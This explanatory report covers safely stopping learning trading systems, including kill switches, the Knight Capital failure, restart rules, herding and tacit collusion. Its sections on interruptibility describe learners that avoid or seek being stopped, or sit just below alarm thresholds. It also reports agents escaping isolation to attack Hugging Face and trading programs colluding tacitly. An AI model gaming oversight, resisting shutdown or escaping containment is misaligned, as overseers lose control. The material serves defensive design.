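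These rates come from a simulator with one share and one monitored account, and the same researchers wrote the trading programs and the detectors. A real firm's rates could be higher or lower. Article 13 requires firms to review at least once a year how well their system limits both false alerts and missed cases. False alerts are straightforward to count, but missed cases produce no alert. Some firms in the FCA's review re-examined a random sample of closed alerts, which catches reviewers' mistakes but not cases that the system never flagged. A firm can estimate how many cases its system misses by adding invented examples of manipulation to a copy of its order records and counting how many the system finds. The estimate will be too favourable if the people who wrote the detector also invent the examples.

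## Stopping the system safely

When an alarm turns out to be real, the firm has to restrain the system or stop it. The usual tool is a kill switch, a function that cancels a system's open orders and stops it from sending more. The switch does nothing about the shares the system already holds, so the firm can keep losing money on them even when the switch works as intended.

### What a kill switch does and leaves undone

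Article 12 of the European Commission's RTS 6 requires firms to have a kill function. In an emergency, a firm must be able to withdraw any or all of its waiting orders at once, from one exchange or from every exchange it uses. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. Otherwise, it could not stop one faulty system and leave the others running. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that a firm with several trading systems doesn't need one button for all of them, but a single decision must be enough to withdraw all its orders, or any subset, at once.

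*Emergency Controls*, a manual from the trading software company CQG, describes a screen that lets users cancel orders by trader, share or algorithm. They can limit the request to buy orders, sell orders or the current day's orders. Users must confirm the request, and the manual warns them to check their choices. A user who ticked "current day only" by mistake would leave older orders in the book.

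The switch should block new orders before it cancels the old ones. Otherwise, if the cancellations take a second, the example system can send 20 new orders for 4,000 shares in that time. Some of the old orders may also trade before the exchange processes their cancellation, so the firm has to check its position again afterwards.

Suppose the example system holds 5,000 shares, worth €250,000, when someone stops it. The order book in the first example had buyers for only 1,300 shares at its two best prices, so selling everything at once would push the price down. If selling this way costs an average of 0.4%, or 20 cents a share, the firm loses €1,000. If it keeps the shares and the price falls by 2%, it loses €5,000. By the earlier estimate, a fall at least that large happens about one day in six.

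The price could also rise, so closing at once means paying a certain €1,000 to avoid an uncertain gain or loss. Selling evenly over an hour is a middle course. About 235,000 shares change hands in an hour, so selling 5,000 more should move the price by much less than 0.4%. Ordinary price movements during the sale would add a gain or loss with a standard deviation of about €1,000.

Whichever course the firm chooses, its own checks can get in the way. If the gateway rejects every order once the system has lost €15,000, it also rejects the sales that would end the loss, and a further 2% fall in price then takes the day's loss to €20,000. If a price collar is centred on a frozen price of €50 while the share really trades at €49, it blocks every sale at a realistic price. A faulty system could also use up the firm's message limit and leave no messages for the kill switch, because Article 15 of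 RTS 6 counts cancellations as messages.

The gateway therefore needs a separate rule for trades that reduce a position. For a long position, it is:

open sell orders + new sell order ≤ shares held

After the system reaches its loss limit, the gateway still accepts orders that reduce the firm's position. If the firm holds 5,000 shares and already has 3,000 on offer, the gateway accepts a sale of up to 2,000 more. The rule has to count open orders. Otherwise, a closing program that sent its orders twice because the first confirmations arrived late could leave the firm 5,000 shares short. The limit on order size can stay in force, since the program can sell 5,000 shares in five orders of 1,000. A simple preprogrammed routine should do the selling, because the firm no longer trusts the learner.

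### From pausing the learning to disconnecting

Most alarms do not justify pulling the switch. ESMA describes remedies that a firm defines in advance, starting with one algorithm in one share, market or client account and extending to the whole algorithm, a withdrawal from the market or the kill function. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends a similar scale for AI agents in general, from slowing and pausing an agent to isolating it and shutting it down. For the example system, the scale could look like this:

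| Step | Who or what triggers it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause learning | Code, on any drift alarm | The system keeps what it has already learned and stops adapting |
| Return to the last approved fixed version | The risk officer, if learning caused the change or nobody explains the alarm in time | The old version may not suit today's market, or the software around it |
| Cut the usual order from 200 shares to 100 | Code, when the system's trades move the price more than they did in tests | A runaway fault still reaches the position limit in 2.5 seconds |
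| Allow only trades that reduce the position | Code, at a loss of €7,500 | One-sided quotes show other traders that the system has to sell |
| Cancel all orders | Code, at a loss of €15,000, or any trader, risk officer or compliance officer | The position remains, and the market loses a market maker |
| Close the position | A designated person, using the separate selling routine | It costs about €1,000 and adds sales to a falling market |
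| Disconnect | The person on duty, when cancellations fail or nobody knows which orders are live | The firm can no longer sell, and its orders may stay in the book |

A false alarm costs much more at some steps than at others. The example system earns about €1,000 a day, so an hour without orders costs roughly €120 in lost profit, while closing a full position costs €1,000. Code can therefore take the cheap steps without human approval. A person should normally decide whether to close the position, because the right speed depends on the market and on what else the firm holds. If the shares hedge another position, for instance, selling them creates a new risk.

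The response to a fault does not have to follow the steps in order. A system that buys 4,000 shares a second should go straight to cancellation. For slower systems, the best response may be to restore human approval. AllPath's code would have done this after a large enough loss, but the study never tested it.

A system should be easy to stop and harder to restart. RTS 6 requires compliance staff either to have access to the kill function or to be in contact at all times with someone who does. But access alone doesn't make people act. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an accident at a Massachusetts railway station in February 2026, when a man fell and became trapped at the bottom of an escalator. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

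Perez, a law professor, argues that stopping is an institutional practice as much as a technical one. It requires a working stop device, people with the authority to use it, an agreed standard of evidence, and agreement on whose judgement counts. On a trading desk, a junior risk officer may hesitate to stop a profitable system on a suspicion. The firm can make stopping easier by writing down the triggers and promising that nobody will be held responsible for profit lost when they stop a system in good faith.

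Perez also points out that anyone can safely halt an escalator, but abruptly halting a chemical plant can cause the leak the stop was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in sequence. Trading systems are more like the plant. Article 14 of RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorderly trading conditions. They must also have a written policy for using the kill function, and other arrangements for managing the remaining orders and positions.

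### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares in 2011 and 2012. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its order router made unwanted trades for 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The router was preprogrammed and did not learn. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

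The New York Stock Exchange was about to open a new programme for small investors' orders. To take part, Knight wrote new code for its router, SMARS, which split customers' parent orders into child orders and sent them to exchanges. Knight intended the new code to replace Power Peg, a function it had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. The new code reused the yes-or-no flag on each order that had once switched Power Peg on.

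Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. If anything switched Power Peg on again, it would no longer stop when the parent order was complete.

From 27 July 2012, Knight installed the new code in stages. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check, and nobody noticed the omission. The flag now started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

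The first warnings came at about 8:01 on 1 August. Before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

After the market opened, the eighth server sent child orders continuously. Over 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and a short position of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume.

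The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, or $170,000 a second, but the final amount depended on what Knight's positions were worth when it got rid of them. When the orders stopped, Knight still had unwanted long and short positions totaling $6.65 billion.

Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up at the opening in an account with a $2 million limit that no code enforced. The monitoring screen did not display limits or raise automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account also held positions from other sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. One of the firm's trading groups used strategies that shut down automatically after a set loss, but the router had no such stop.

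Knight also had no procedure for such an emergency, so its technology staff looked for the fault while the router kept sending orders. In one attempt they made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers still contained Power Peg, and incoming orders still carried the flag, so the faulty function started there too.

Returning to the last approved version, the second step in the table above, carries the same danger. Suppose the example system's old policy gave order sizes in shares, while the new one gives them in lots of 100, which other code converts to shares. If the firm restores the old policy but forgets to remove the converter, an order for 200 shares becomes one for 20,000. The gateway would reject that order, but the restored system would still be broken. An approved version should therefore include everything the policy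 depends on, and the firm should practise restoring all of it.

The SEC (2013) concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. A rule to disconnect first and look for the cause afterwards would have helped more than a better diagnosis. At the average rate of loss, stopping the system after five minutes would have kept the loss to about $50 million. Ten months before this failure, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a desk mistakenly traded on test data, and it had fixed that system without reviewing its controls as a whole. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first the SEC brought under the market access rule.

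### How a stop changes what a system learns

If staff had stopped Knight's router and restarted it unchanged, it would have repeated the same error. But a learning system may behave differently after a stop, because the stop becomes part of the data it learns from.

A self-adapting system may learn to avoid being stopped. Suppose a supervisor stops the example system whenever its position passes 4,000 shares. The system might learn to hold smaller positions, which the firm would welcome. Or it might learn to stay at 3,990 shares all day, which would leave the risk almost unchanged without triggering the stop that would alert the firm.

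A self-adapting trading system may learn to seek a stop. Suppose it holds 5,000 shares in a falling market and loses €20 at each step. If the program records a reward of zero while the system is stopped, stopping appears better than continuing, and the system learns to prefer actions that lead to a stop. The firm still owns the shares and is losing money, but the data the system learns from no longer include the loss.

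*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines how to keep a learning agent from learning to avoid or seek interruption. In its example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner would rather it went out.

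Their first step is to treat a stop as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. When an operator presses the button, the agent follows an interruption policy, such as "withdraw both quotes", in place of its own. The interrupted agent picks action a in state s with probability:

θ × I(s) × π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ × I(s)) × π(a | s)

Here π is the agent's own policy and π_INT is the interruption policy. I(s) is 1 if the operator has called for a stop in state s and 0 if not. θ is the probability that the agent obeys, and it rises towards 1 over time.

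An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy still converges to the one that would be best if nobody ever stopped it again. Such an agent obeys each stop but does not plan around future ones.

An agent that takes interruptions into account when planning can end up avoiding them, as a small example shows. In the first of two states, a cautious action earns 0.9 and leaves the agent where it is. A bolder action earns 1 but leads to the second state, where an operator interrupts the agent at least half the time and forces it to take an action that earns 0. Each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's. Without interruptions, the bold action is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and the cautious one is worth 1.8. With interruptions, the bold action is worth at most 1.75, so the agent always chooses the cautious action and never enters the state where the operator could interrupt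 it.

The third step compares Q-learning, which the example system uses, with a similar method called Sarsa. Q-learning updates each entry in its table using the value of the best action in the next state. Sarsa uses the value of the action the system actually takes next, even if an operator imposed it.

Take the earlier table, with 12 for keeping both quotes in a falling market, 11 for lowering them, and 15 for the best action once the price is steady. Suppose developers add "withdraw both quotes" as an action for the operator, with a value of 2. The system keeps its quotes, earns nothing in that step, and the price steadies. Then the operator stops it. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the entry for keeping the quotes changes as follows:

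Q-learning: 12 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 15 − 12) = 12.15

Sarsa: 12 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 2 − 12) = 10.98

With Sarsa, one stop has pushed the entry below 11, so the system will now lower its quotes in a falling market, even though keeping them did no harm. Q-learning's update does not use the imposed action. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that Sarsa is not. They repair Sarsa by updating with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the imposed one.

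The proof requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, so the agent must sometimes ignore the stop button to learn what happens when it continues. One permitted schedule sets the chance of ignoring a stop at c/log t after t steps, where c is a constant of at most 1. With c = 1, the agent would still ignore 7% of stops after a million steps. A firm could accept this in a simulator but not in a live market. The proof also assumes a finite table of values, whereas most trading systems use neural networks.

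### What researchers have found since 2016

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) is a set of small test problems for learning agents. In one, the agent can take a detour to a button that prevents it from being interrupted. The paper classes Sarsa and policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of estimating values, as not safely interruptible, though a simple change sometimes helps. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the question of safe interruption to several agents that learn at once.

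Recording stops carelessly can spoil even a suitable method. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, trained a simulated spacecraft to land while a simulated expert could press an emergency stop. Stops carried no penalty, but when the program recorded each one as the end of the task, the learner lost all the rewards it expected to earn later. It then put avoiding stops above everything else, and its success rate collapsed.

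The same happens in the example system. If the program treats a stop as the end of the episode, it drops the next state's value, and the Q-learning update becomes 12 + 0.1 × (0 − 12) = 10.8, even lower than Sarsa's result. Pronovost and colleagues fix this by marking the episode as cut short and keeping the next state's value in the update, which restores the result to 12.15.

Unlike Orseau and Armstrong, they mainly wanted the learner to learn from each stop, since a supervisor who presses the button usually has a reason. But a stop shows only that something was wrong, not what to do instead. When the expert stopped the craft for descending too fast near the ground, a learner trained only to avoid stops kept away from the ground altogether. A market maker trained the same way could avoid every stop by never quoting.

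Pronovost and colleagues got better results by training the learner to stay close to its earlier policy as well as to avoid stops. In one set of simulations, their method succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 62% for a learner trained only to avoid stops. When the stop came 32 steps late, the rates were 99% and 1%, because the learner trained only to avoid stops was penalized for the wrong actions. On a trading desk, where a supervisor may need 15 seconds to react, the example system could send 300 orders between the mistake and the stop. They did not test their method with human supervisors.

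It seems safer for people, rather than the system, to learn from a stop. They can find the cause, correct the reward or the limits, and test the next version, while leaving the stop and the minutes around it out of the training data. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting interrupted episodes can itself introduce bias, so that test has to include situations like the one that led to the stop.

A market maker should prepare for planned stops, such as the exchange's close every evening, by reducing its position. Orseau and Armstrong note that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution from unplanned ones, because the agent ought to plan for them. Developers can include the closing time in the state and the cost of holding shares overnight in the reward, and keep emergency stops out of both.

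Other researchers have studied agents that understand they can be switched off. Such an agent should obey the shutdown button, neither prevent nor cause its use, pass these habits on to any agents it creates, and otherwise do its job. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward signal can guarantee all of this behavior if the agent can tamper with its own reward and some disastrous outcomes earn a positive reward. Perez reports a related proof by Benavoli and colleagues that a penalty for disobeying would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task. This is the extreme case of the problem described earlier, in which a large enough profit always outweighed the penalty.

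*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to convert any goal into one that accepts shutdown. It also explains the weakness of an older approach, in which an agent accepts shutdown because it is unsure what people want and treats the request as information about that. The older approach works only if the agent is already trying to do what people want, so it would not work for the example system, which is trying to earn euros.

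The example system can only move its quotes, so it cannot reach the stop button. An LLM agent that can run code and start other agents might be able to, and these results are a reason not to rely on training alone for such an agent.

### Drills and restarting

A firm that has never used its kill switch does not know whether it works. Article 14 of RTS 6 requires firms to review and test their business continuity arrangements every year, including their policy for using the kill function. The yearly stress test must also show that the kill function can withstand heavy order flows. ESMA suggests considering a retest after certain changes, including changes to the kill switch's logic.

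Annual drills give staff little practice at stopping the system, which they must do correctly within seconds. An hour's stop costs the example system about €120 in lost profit, so a monthly drill would cost less than €1,500 a year. Staff should measure how long it takes from the decision to the exchange's last confirmation, how many orders trade in between, and whether the firm's record of its position then matches the exchange's. Some drills should start with a problem, such as a frozen price feed or an absent risk officer. In others, staff should practise restoring the old version, the step that went wrong at Knight.

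Rules on restarting a system are less detailed than rules on stopping one. Of the 40 AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed, 7 contained binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully specified when it may resume. RTS 6 is a little more specific. It lets only a designated person restart a throttled system and calls for timely resumption after a disruption, where appropriate, but it does not list what the firm must establish before resuming.

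A sensible list for the example system would require that:

- staff have found the cause and reproduced it in a test;
- the firm's records of its orders and position match the exchange's;
- the version about to start is the last fully tested one, together with the software around it;
- someone who does not report to the trader has agreed.

If nobody can find the cause, the firm could restart the fixed version with learning off and tighter limits. The restart should be gradual, beginning at a twentieth of normal size, as in the small live trial described earlier. Perez gives an example of a staged return outside finance. Anthropic withdrew its model Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 after a US government order, trained a filter against the weakness the government had cited, and restored access worldwide by 1 July.

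The day's loss total must carry over when the system restarts. If each restart reset it to zero, three faulty runs could lose €45,000 in a day under a daily limit of €15,000.

Another hour of investigation before restarting costs €120, and a repeat of the fault could cost €15,000. The extra hour is worth the money if it lowers the chance of a repeat by more than 0.8 percentage points. This low threshold favours investigating longer, even though traders will press for a quick restart.

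### A stop that does not need the learner's cooperation

Safe interruptibility gives a learner no reason to resist a stop, but the firm must still be able to stop one that resists or is broken. The *Singapore Consensus* advises developers to build shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning, where the agent cannot tamper with them. For a trading system, this means that a separate gateway holds the exchange login and the learner never does. When the gateway closes, nothing the learner sends can reach the market.

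There is now a practical example of why this separation matters. Perez recounts a security test in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which the company had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to communicate and broke out onto the internet. About 700 compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion with its own defences, without knowing where it came from. The episode is weak evidence about trading systems because it involved software agents in a test with reduced safeguards, but Hugging Face was able to stop them without their cooperation.

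An outside stop still needs a trigger, and a system that has learned to hold 3,990 shares will not set off an alarm at 4,000. The arrangement described earlier, in which a fixed version trades while a copy learns, helps because the live version learns nothing from being stopped. Before releasing the copy, staff can also check whether it has started holding positions just below the alarm thresholds.

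The firm's gateway can fail too, so the firm needs a way to stop its orders that doesn't depend on its own systems. RTS 6 requires a broker that gives clients direct access to an exchange to be able to halt their orders. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to have their own kill function. They can use it when a member asks because it is technically unable to delete its orders, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension. The broker and the exchange can only cancel orders, so the firm would still own its 5,000 shares. It needs a second way to sell them, such as an account with another broker, and should include that account in its drills.

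## When many adaptive systems trade in the same market

A kill switch protects a firm from its own system, but many systems together can harm a market even when no firm has a reason to stop its own. Suppose forty firms each run a copy of the example system, and every copy holds its permitted 5,000 shares. Together they own 200,000 shares, worth €10 million, or 10% of a day's volume. If all forty sell in response to the same event, they can send orders for all these shares in 1.25 seconds. The market normally takes about 51 minutes to trade that many.

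Each firm set its position limit on the assumption that 0.25% of a day's volume is easy to sell. That is true only while the other firms aren't selling too. By a common rule of thumb, the effect of a sale on the price grows with the square root of its size:

price move ≈ daily standard deviation × √(shares sold / daily volume)

For one copy, this gives 2% × √0.0025 = 0.1%, or five cents a share, which costs the firm €250 on a full position. For forty copies, it gives 2% × √0.1 = 0.63%, or about 32 cents a share, which costs each firm about €1,600. The rule describes sales spread over hours, so selling everything in a second or two would cost far more.

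The firms' own limits can make the copies act together. In the scale of responses described earlier, code restricts the system to trades that reduce its position once it has lost €7,500. A full position loses that much when the price falls by €1.50, or 3%. At that price, all forty market makers withdraw their buy orders at once, and sellers have to find other buyers.

Lower limits for each firm would not solve this. Holding the forty copies to 5,000 shares in total would leave each with at most 125, less than one usual order. A firm's gateway also can't count other firms' shares, because firms don't publish their positions during the day.

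### Herding

Regulators use "herding" loosely for many traders moving the same way at the same time. Lee (2026), in slides on generative AI and financial stability, defines it more narrowly as disregarding private information to follow market trends, and separates it from "model monoculture", in which traders act alike because they use similar models. The forty copies sell together because they run the same policy on the same prices, even if they never watch one another. Systems built by different firms can also act alike if they use similar data or pursue similar goals, and AFM warns that shared inputs and optimisation targets can lead to feedback loops.

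On quiet days the copies grow apart because each one learns from different sellers. When the whole market falls, they become more alike, because every copy with a long position loses money in the same state at the same time and lowers the same entry in its table. The copies may therefore look varied for months and then act alike in a market-wide fall, when differences between them matter most.

In May 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB) published an experiment on how learning systems behave in a run. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, had AI agents play investors in a mutual fund, each deciding independently whether to redeem its shares for cash. A very weak fund fails whatever the investors do, and a very strong one survives even if they all redeem. A fund between these extremes survives if the investors stay and fails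 if they all redeem, so each investor's best choice depends on what the others do.

When Q-learning investors played the game, they all redeemed, even when the fund was strong enough that nobody had a reason to leave. The LLM investors never redeemed from a strong fund, but their choices were hard to predict when the fund's strength was in the middle range.

The researchers trace the Q-learning result to the "hot stove effect", named after the cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose staying in the fund pays 2 if the fund survives and 0 if it fails, which happens one time in ten, and redeeming always pays 1. Staying is worth 1.8 on average. A learner with a learning rate of 0.5 holds the value 1.8 for staying and then lives through one failure:

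new value = 1.8 + 0.5 × (0 − 1.8) = 0.9

This is below 1, so the learner now redeems. It can correct the mistake only if random exploration leads it to stay in the fund again. If many other investors have left by then, a fund of middling strength may fail again, which would reinforce the mistake.

The LLM investors do not learn from payoffs, so past failures did not affect them. To find out why the investors disagreed, the researchers had another language model read each one's written reasoning and record what that investor expected the others to do. In the middle range, identical models with identical instructions formed different expectations, because economic theory allows either outcome and the prompt gave no reason to prefer one.

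The researchers then gave each LLM investor its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund's strength. This made the models' expectations more alike and led them to take the same action, while the Q-learning investors did not respond to the information. So firms may act alike even when each has its own data.

The experiment is about fund redemptions rather than share trading, and each investor has only two choices. Anand and colleagues extend the findings to bank runs, currency attacks and runs on stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value). A market maker faces a partly similar problem, because if it expects others to sell, it does better to sell before them. But it can also lower its quotes by a cent and wait, which could weaken the rush to sell.

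On 4 June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched a simulated financial market with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. In the simulation, described in BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), LLM agents act as portfolio managers alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers will watch how the LLM agents interpret information, divide their money between assets and respond to constraints over time, and look for conditions that make the agents' decisions more or less alike. The project's poster also lists tests under stress and tests of ways to change the agents' behaviour.

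If the fixed-rule managers crowd into the same assets as the LLM agents, the news or the constraints are probably the cause, and replacing the AI would not help. BIS lists the project as ongoing and has announced no results. Logos studies portfolio managers, so it will provide little direct evidence about market makers like the example system, which change their quotes many times a minute.

Herding is the Bank of England's main worry about trading agents and will be the focus of its tests, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The article reports Breeden's April letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, in which Breeden rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait-and-see" approach.

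### Tacit collusion

Herding can move a price too far, while collusion among informed traders can keep a price from moving far enough. In tacit collusion, competitors hold back from competing without agreeing to do so or exchanging any message. A simplified example shows why they would profit. Two traders know that a share trading at €50 is worth €51. Every 100 shares they buy raise the price by one cent, and both pay the final price:

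| What the two traders do | Shares each buys | Final price | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 3,333 | €50.67 | €1,111 |
| Both hold back | 2,500 | €50.50 | €1,250 |
| One holds back, one buys more | 2,500 and 3,750 | €50.63 | €938 and €1,406 |

Both systems earn more if both hold back, but each could earn still more by buying more while the other holds back. When both hold back, other investors see a price of €50.50 for a share worth €51, which is less accurate than the €50.67 that competition would give.

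*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies whether learning programs come to hold back by themselves. Its simulated market extends the economist Albert Kyle's standard 1985 model. In each period the asset takes a new value, which a few informed traders know. "Noise traders" place random orders unrelated to the value. Many small investors buy more when the price falls and less when it rises, without regard to information. A market maker then sets the price, weighing the cost of holding shares against the error in the price.

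The informed traders are Q-learning programs with identical settings. They cannot communicate or see one another's orders, and their only memory of the market is the previous period's price and value. After training, the programs earned more than traders who competed with one another would, and prices carried less information and strayed further from the asset's value. The market also became less liquid, meaning trades moved the price more.

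The programs reached this result in two ways, depending on the market. Where noise trading was light and uninformed investors strongly influenced the price, the programs learned a price-trigger strategy. Each program holds back as long as the price stays near the level expected if all of them hold back. If the price moves too far from that level, the programs trade aggressively for a while, which cuts everyone's profit, and then hold back again.

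The threat works because buying more earns an extra €156 once, but each round of competition afterwards costs €139, as the table shows, so two such rounds make it a losing choice. The strategy also depends on traders noticing the extra buying, which raises the price by 12.5 cents. That stands out if noise traders usually move the price by two cents, but not if they usually move it by 50 cents. Dou and colleagues prove that fully rational traders cannot sustain such a strategy when noise is heavy or when the price already tracks the asset's value closely. Where they can sustain it, collusion is stronger when there are fewer informed traders and when those traders give more weight to future profits.

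In markets where a price trigger cannot work, the programs still earned more than competitors would, because of a flaw in how they learned. Aggressive trading has more variable results. For example, a noise purchase of 2,500 shares adds 25 cents to the price, which costs the aggressive trader with 3,333 shares €833 and the cautious one with 2,500 shares €625. After a few unlucky results, a program stops using an aggressive strategy, so it never corrects its low estimate of a strategy that was good on average. A lucky result does no lasting harm to the estimate, because the program keeps using the strategy and later results average the luck out. Over time, all the programs come to trade too cautiously. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", in contrast with the "artificial intelligence" of the price trigger.

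This is much the same flaw as the hot stove effect, but with a different result. Anand and colleagues describe their fund investors as trapped in a "lose-lose" outcome, because leaving early hurt everyone. In the simulation by Dou and colleagues, the cautious traders all gained at the expense of the noise traders. When the programs used price triggers, the losers were mainly the uninformed investors.

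Less noise strengthens the price trigger but weakens the learning flaw, so collusion can arise in both calm and turbulent markets. Programs that forget old results faster earn more from the learning flaw, and their rate of exploration hardly affects those profits. With price triggers, programs that explore more must also learn more slowly to keep profits high.

For the example system, tacit collusion would probably mean a wider spread. If two market makers each quote €49.98 and €50.02 instead of €49.99 and €50.01, they earn €8 instead of €4 each time they buy and sell 200 shares. Neither comes near an operating limit, and surveillance finds no misleading orders. A firm could test for a learned price trigger in a simulator by adding a rival that undercuts the system for a minute and then returns to its old quotes. If the system narrows its own spread sharply, keeps it narrow for a while and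 then widens it again, it may be punishing the rival. This test would miss a system that is merely too cautious, so the firm should also check whether tighter quotes would have earned more.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion". It means a secret agreement and suggests wrongdoing, yet the abstract of Dou and colleagues' paper rules out "agreement, communication, or intent". This is a good argument about blame, and it identifies a gap in the law, since Dou and colleagues accept that competition authorities have traditionally looked for an agreement or communication. But the choice of word doesn't change the price for investors who trade at €50.50 instead of €50.67.

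The evidence is weaker on how often this would happen outside a simulation. Yang (2025), in discussion slides titled *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, points out that the paper examines how the algorithms behave once their learning has stabilised. Real markets may change before that happens. Dou and colleagues call their study a qualitative proof of concept, so its profits cannot serve as estimates for real markets. They quote Gary Gensler, a former SEC chair, as saying that machines in high-frequency trading already cooperate without human input, but his remark is not a measurement.

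Similar behavior has appeared in other simulations. Dou and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues in which programs that set prices for ordinary goods learned to collude. In the research on learned spoofing described earlier, two learning market makers sometimes coordinated.

### Whether firms' models differ enough

The main argument against both worries is that real firms train their systems on different data, choose different designs and trade for different purposes, rather than running forty copies of one program. A pension fund may be buying while a market maker sells. Even the same language model can behave inconsistently, as the fund experiment showed. In the Alpha Arena contest, one model placed about nine times as many trades as another on the same prompt. AI could even reduce herding if it helped firms manage risk better and follow more personalised strategies, according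 to a Bank of England policy paper described in PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading*.

Some arithmetic shows how much difference is needed. Suppose each of the forty systems is equally likely to hold 5,000 shares long or 5,000 short. If ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the standard deviation of their combined position is:

5,000 × √(40 × (1 + 39ρ))

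| Correlation ρ | Chance that two systems are on the same side | Typical combined position | Share of a day's volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 31,600 shares | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 70,000 shares | 3.5% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 112,700 shares | 5.6% |
| 1 | 100% | 200,000 shares | 10% |

The positions of unrelated trading systems largely cancel out. But if every pair in a large group is on the same side 55% of the time instead of 50%, the group's typical combined position more than doubles. It would take hundreds of independent observations of any two of these systems to notice that they were related.

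Firms also act alike without AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026 describes hedge funds that borrow heavily and follow similar strategies in the government bonds of several countries. According to the Bank's market contacts, these funds helped push up interest rates on French government bonds by cutting their borrowing. Other markets were little affected. The funds' managers work for competing firms and presumably did not set out to act alike.

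How similar AI trading systems are probably depends on where firms get them. Dou and colleagues compare a shared supplier to the hub of a wheel, because firms that build on the same underlying model may end up acting together without dealing with one another. They found that identical algorithms make collusion easier but aren't necessary for it. They also argue that no trader would want to upgrade to a better algorithm, because the others would upgrade too, until nobody made much money. This seems doubtful, since trading firms have competed for decades to be faster and better informed even when rivals soon caught up.

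The argument from diversity is therefore strong for the market as a whole but weak for a group of market makers in one share, because they see the same order book, earn money in the same way and face similar limits. Supervisors do not know how alike these firms' systems are, but they could find out by comparing them on the same recorded situations, as a firm does with a retrained version and the last tested one. The firms would have to give the supervisor access to their systems, but not each other.

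It is also unclear how much trading these systems do. Anand and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic trading based on machine learning makes up 60–70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets. That figure probably includes ordinary algorithms that only use a model's forecasts, because FMSB found that AI was most often used this way.

### How circuit breakers work today

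The main safeguard for a whole market is the circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading when prices pass a set threshold. In the United States, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close halts trading in all shares for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% halts it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The halts at 7% and 13% don't apply in the last 35 minutes of trading. The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020.

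The US also limits price moves in single shares. For the largest companies, trades during most of the day must stay within 5% of the average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of this band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. EU law requires each exchange to be able to halt or restrict trading after a large price move, but leaves the thresholds to the exchange. Many exchanges respond to such a move with a short auction, which collects buy and sell orders for a few minutes and matches them at one price. No single halt covers all the exchanges in Europe.

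Circuit breakers respond to a fall that has already happened. If the US rule for single shares applied to the share the forty copies trade, a sudden drop would trigger it at about €47.50. By then each full position would have lost €12,500, or €500,000 across all forty firms, and every copy would have stopped buying when the price reached €48.50. The rule can also miss a gradual fall, because the reference price moves with the market. A share that fell by 1% every five minutes would lose about 11% in an hour without triggering a pause.

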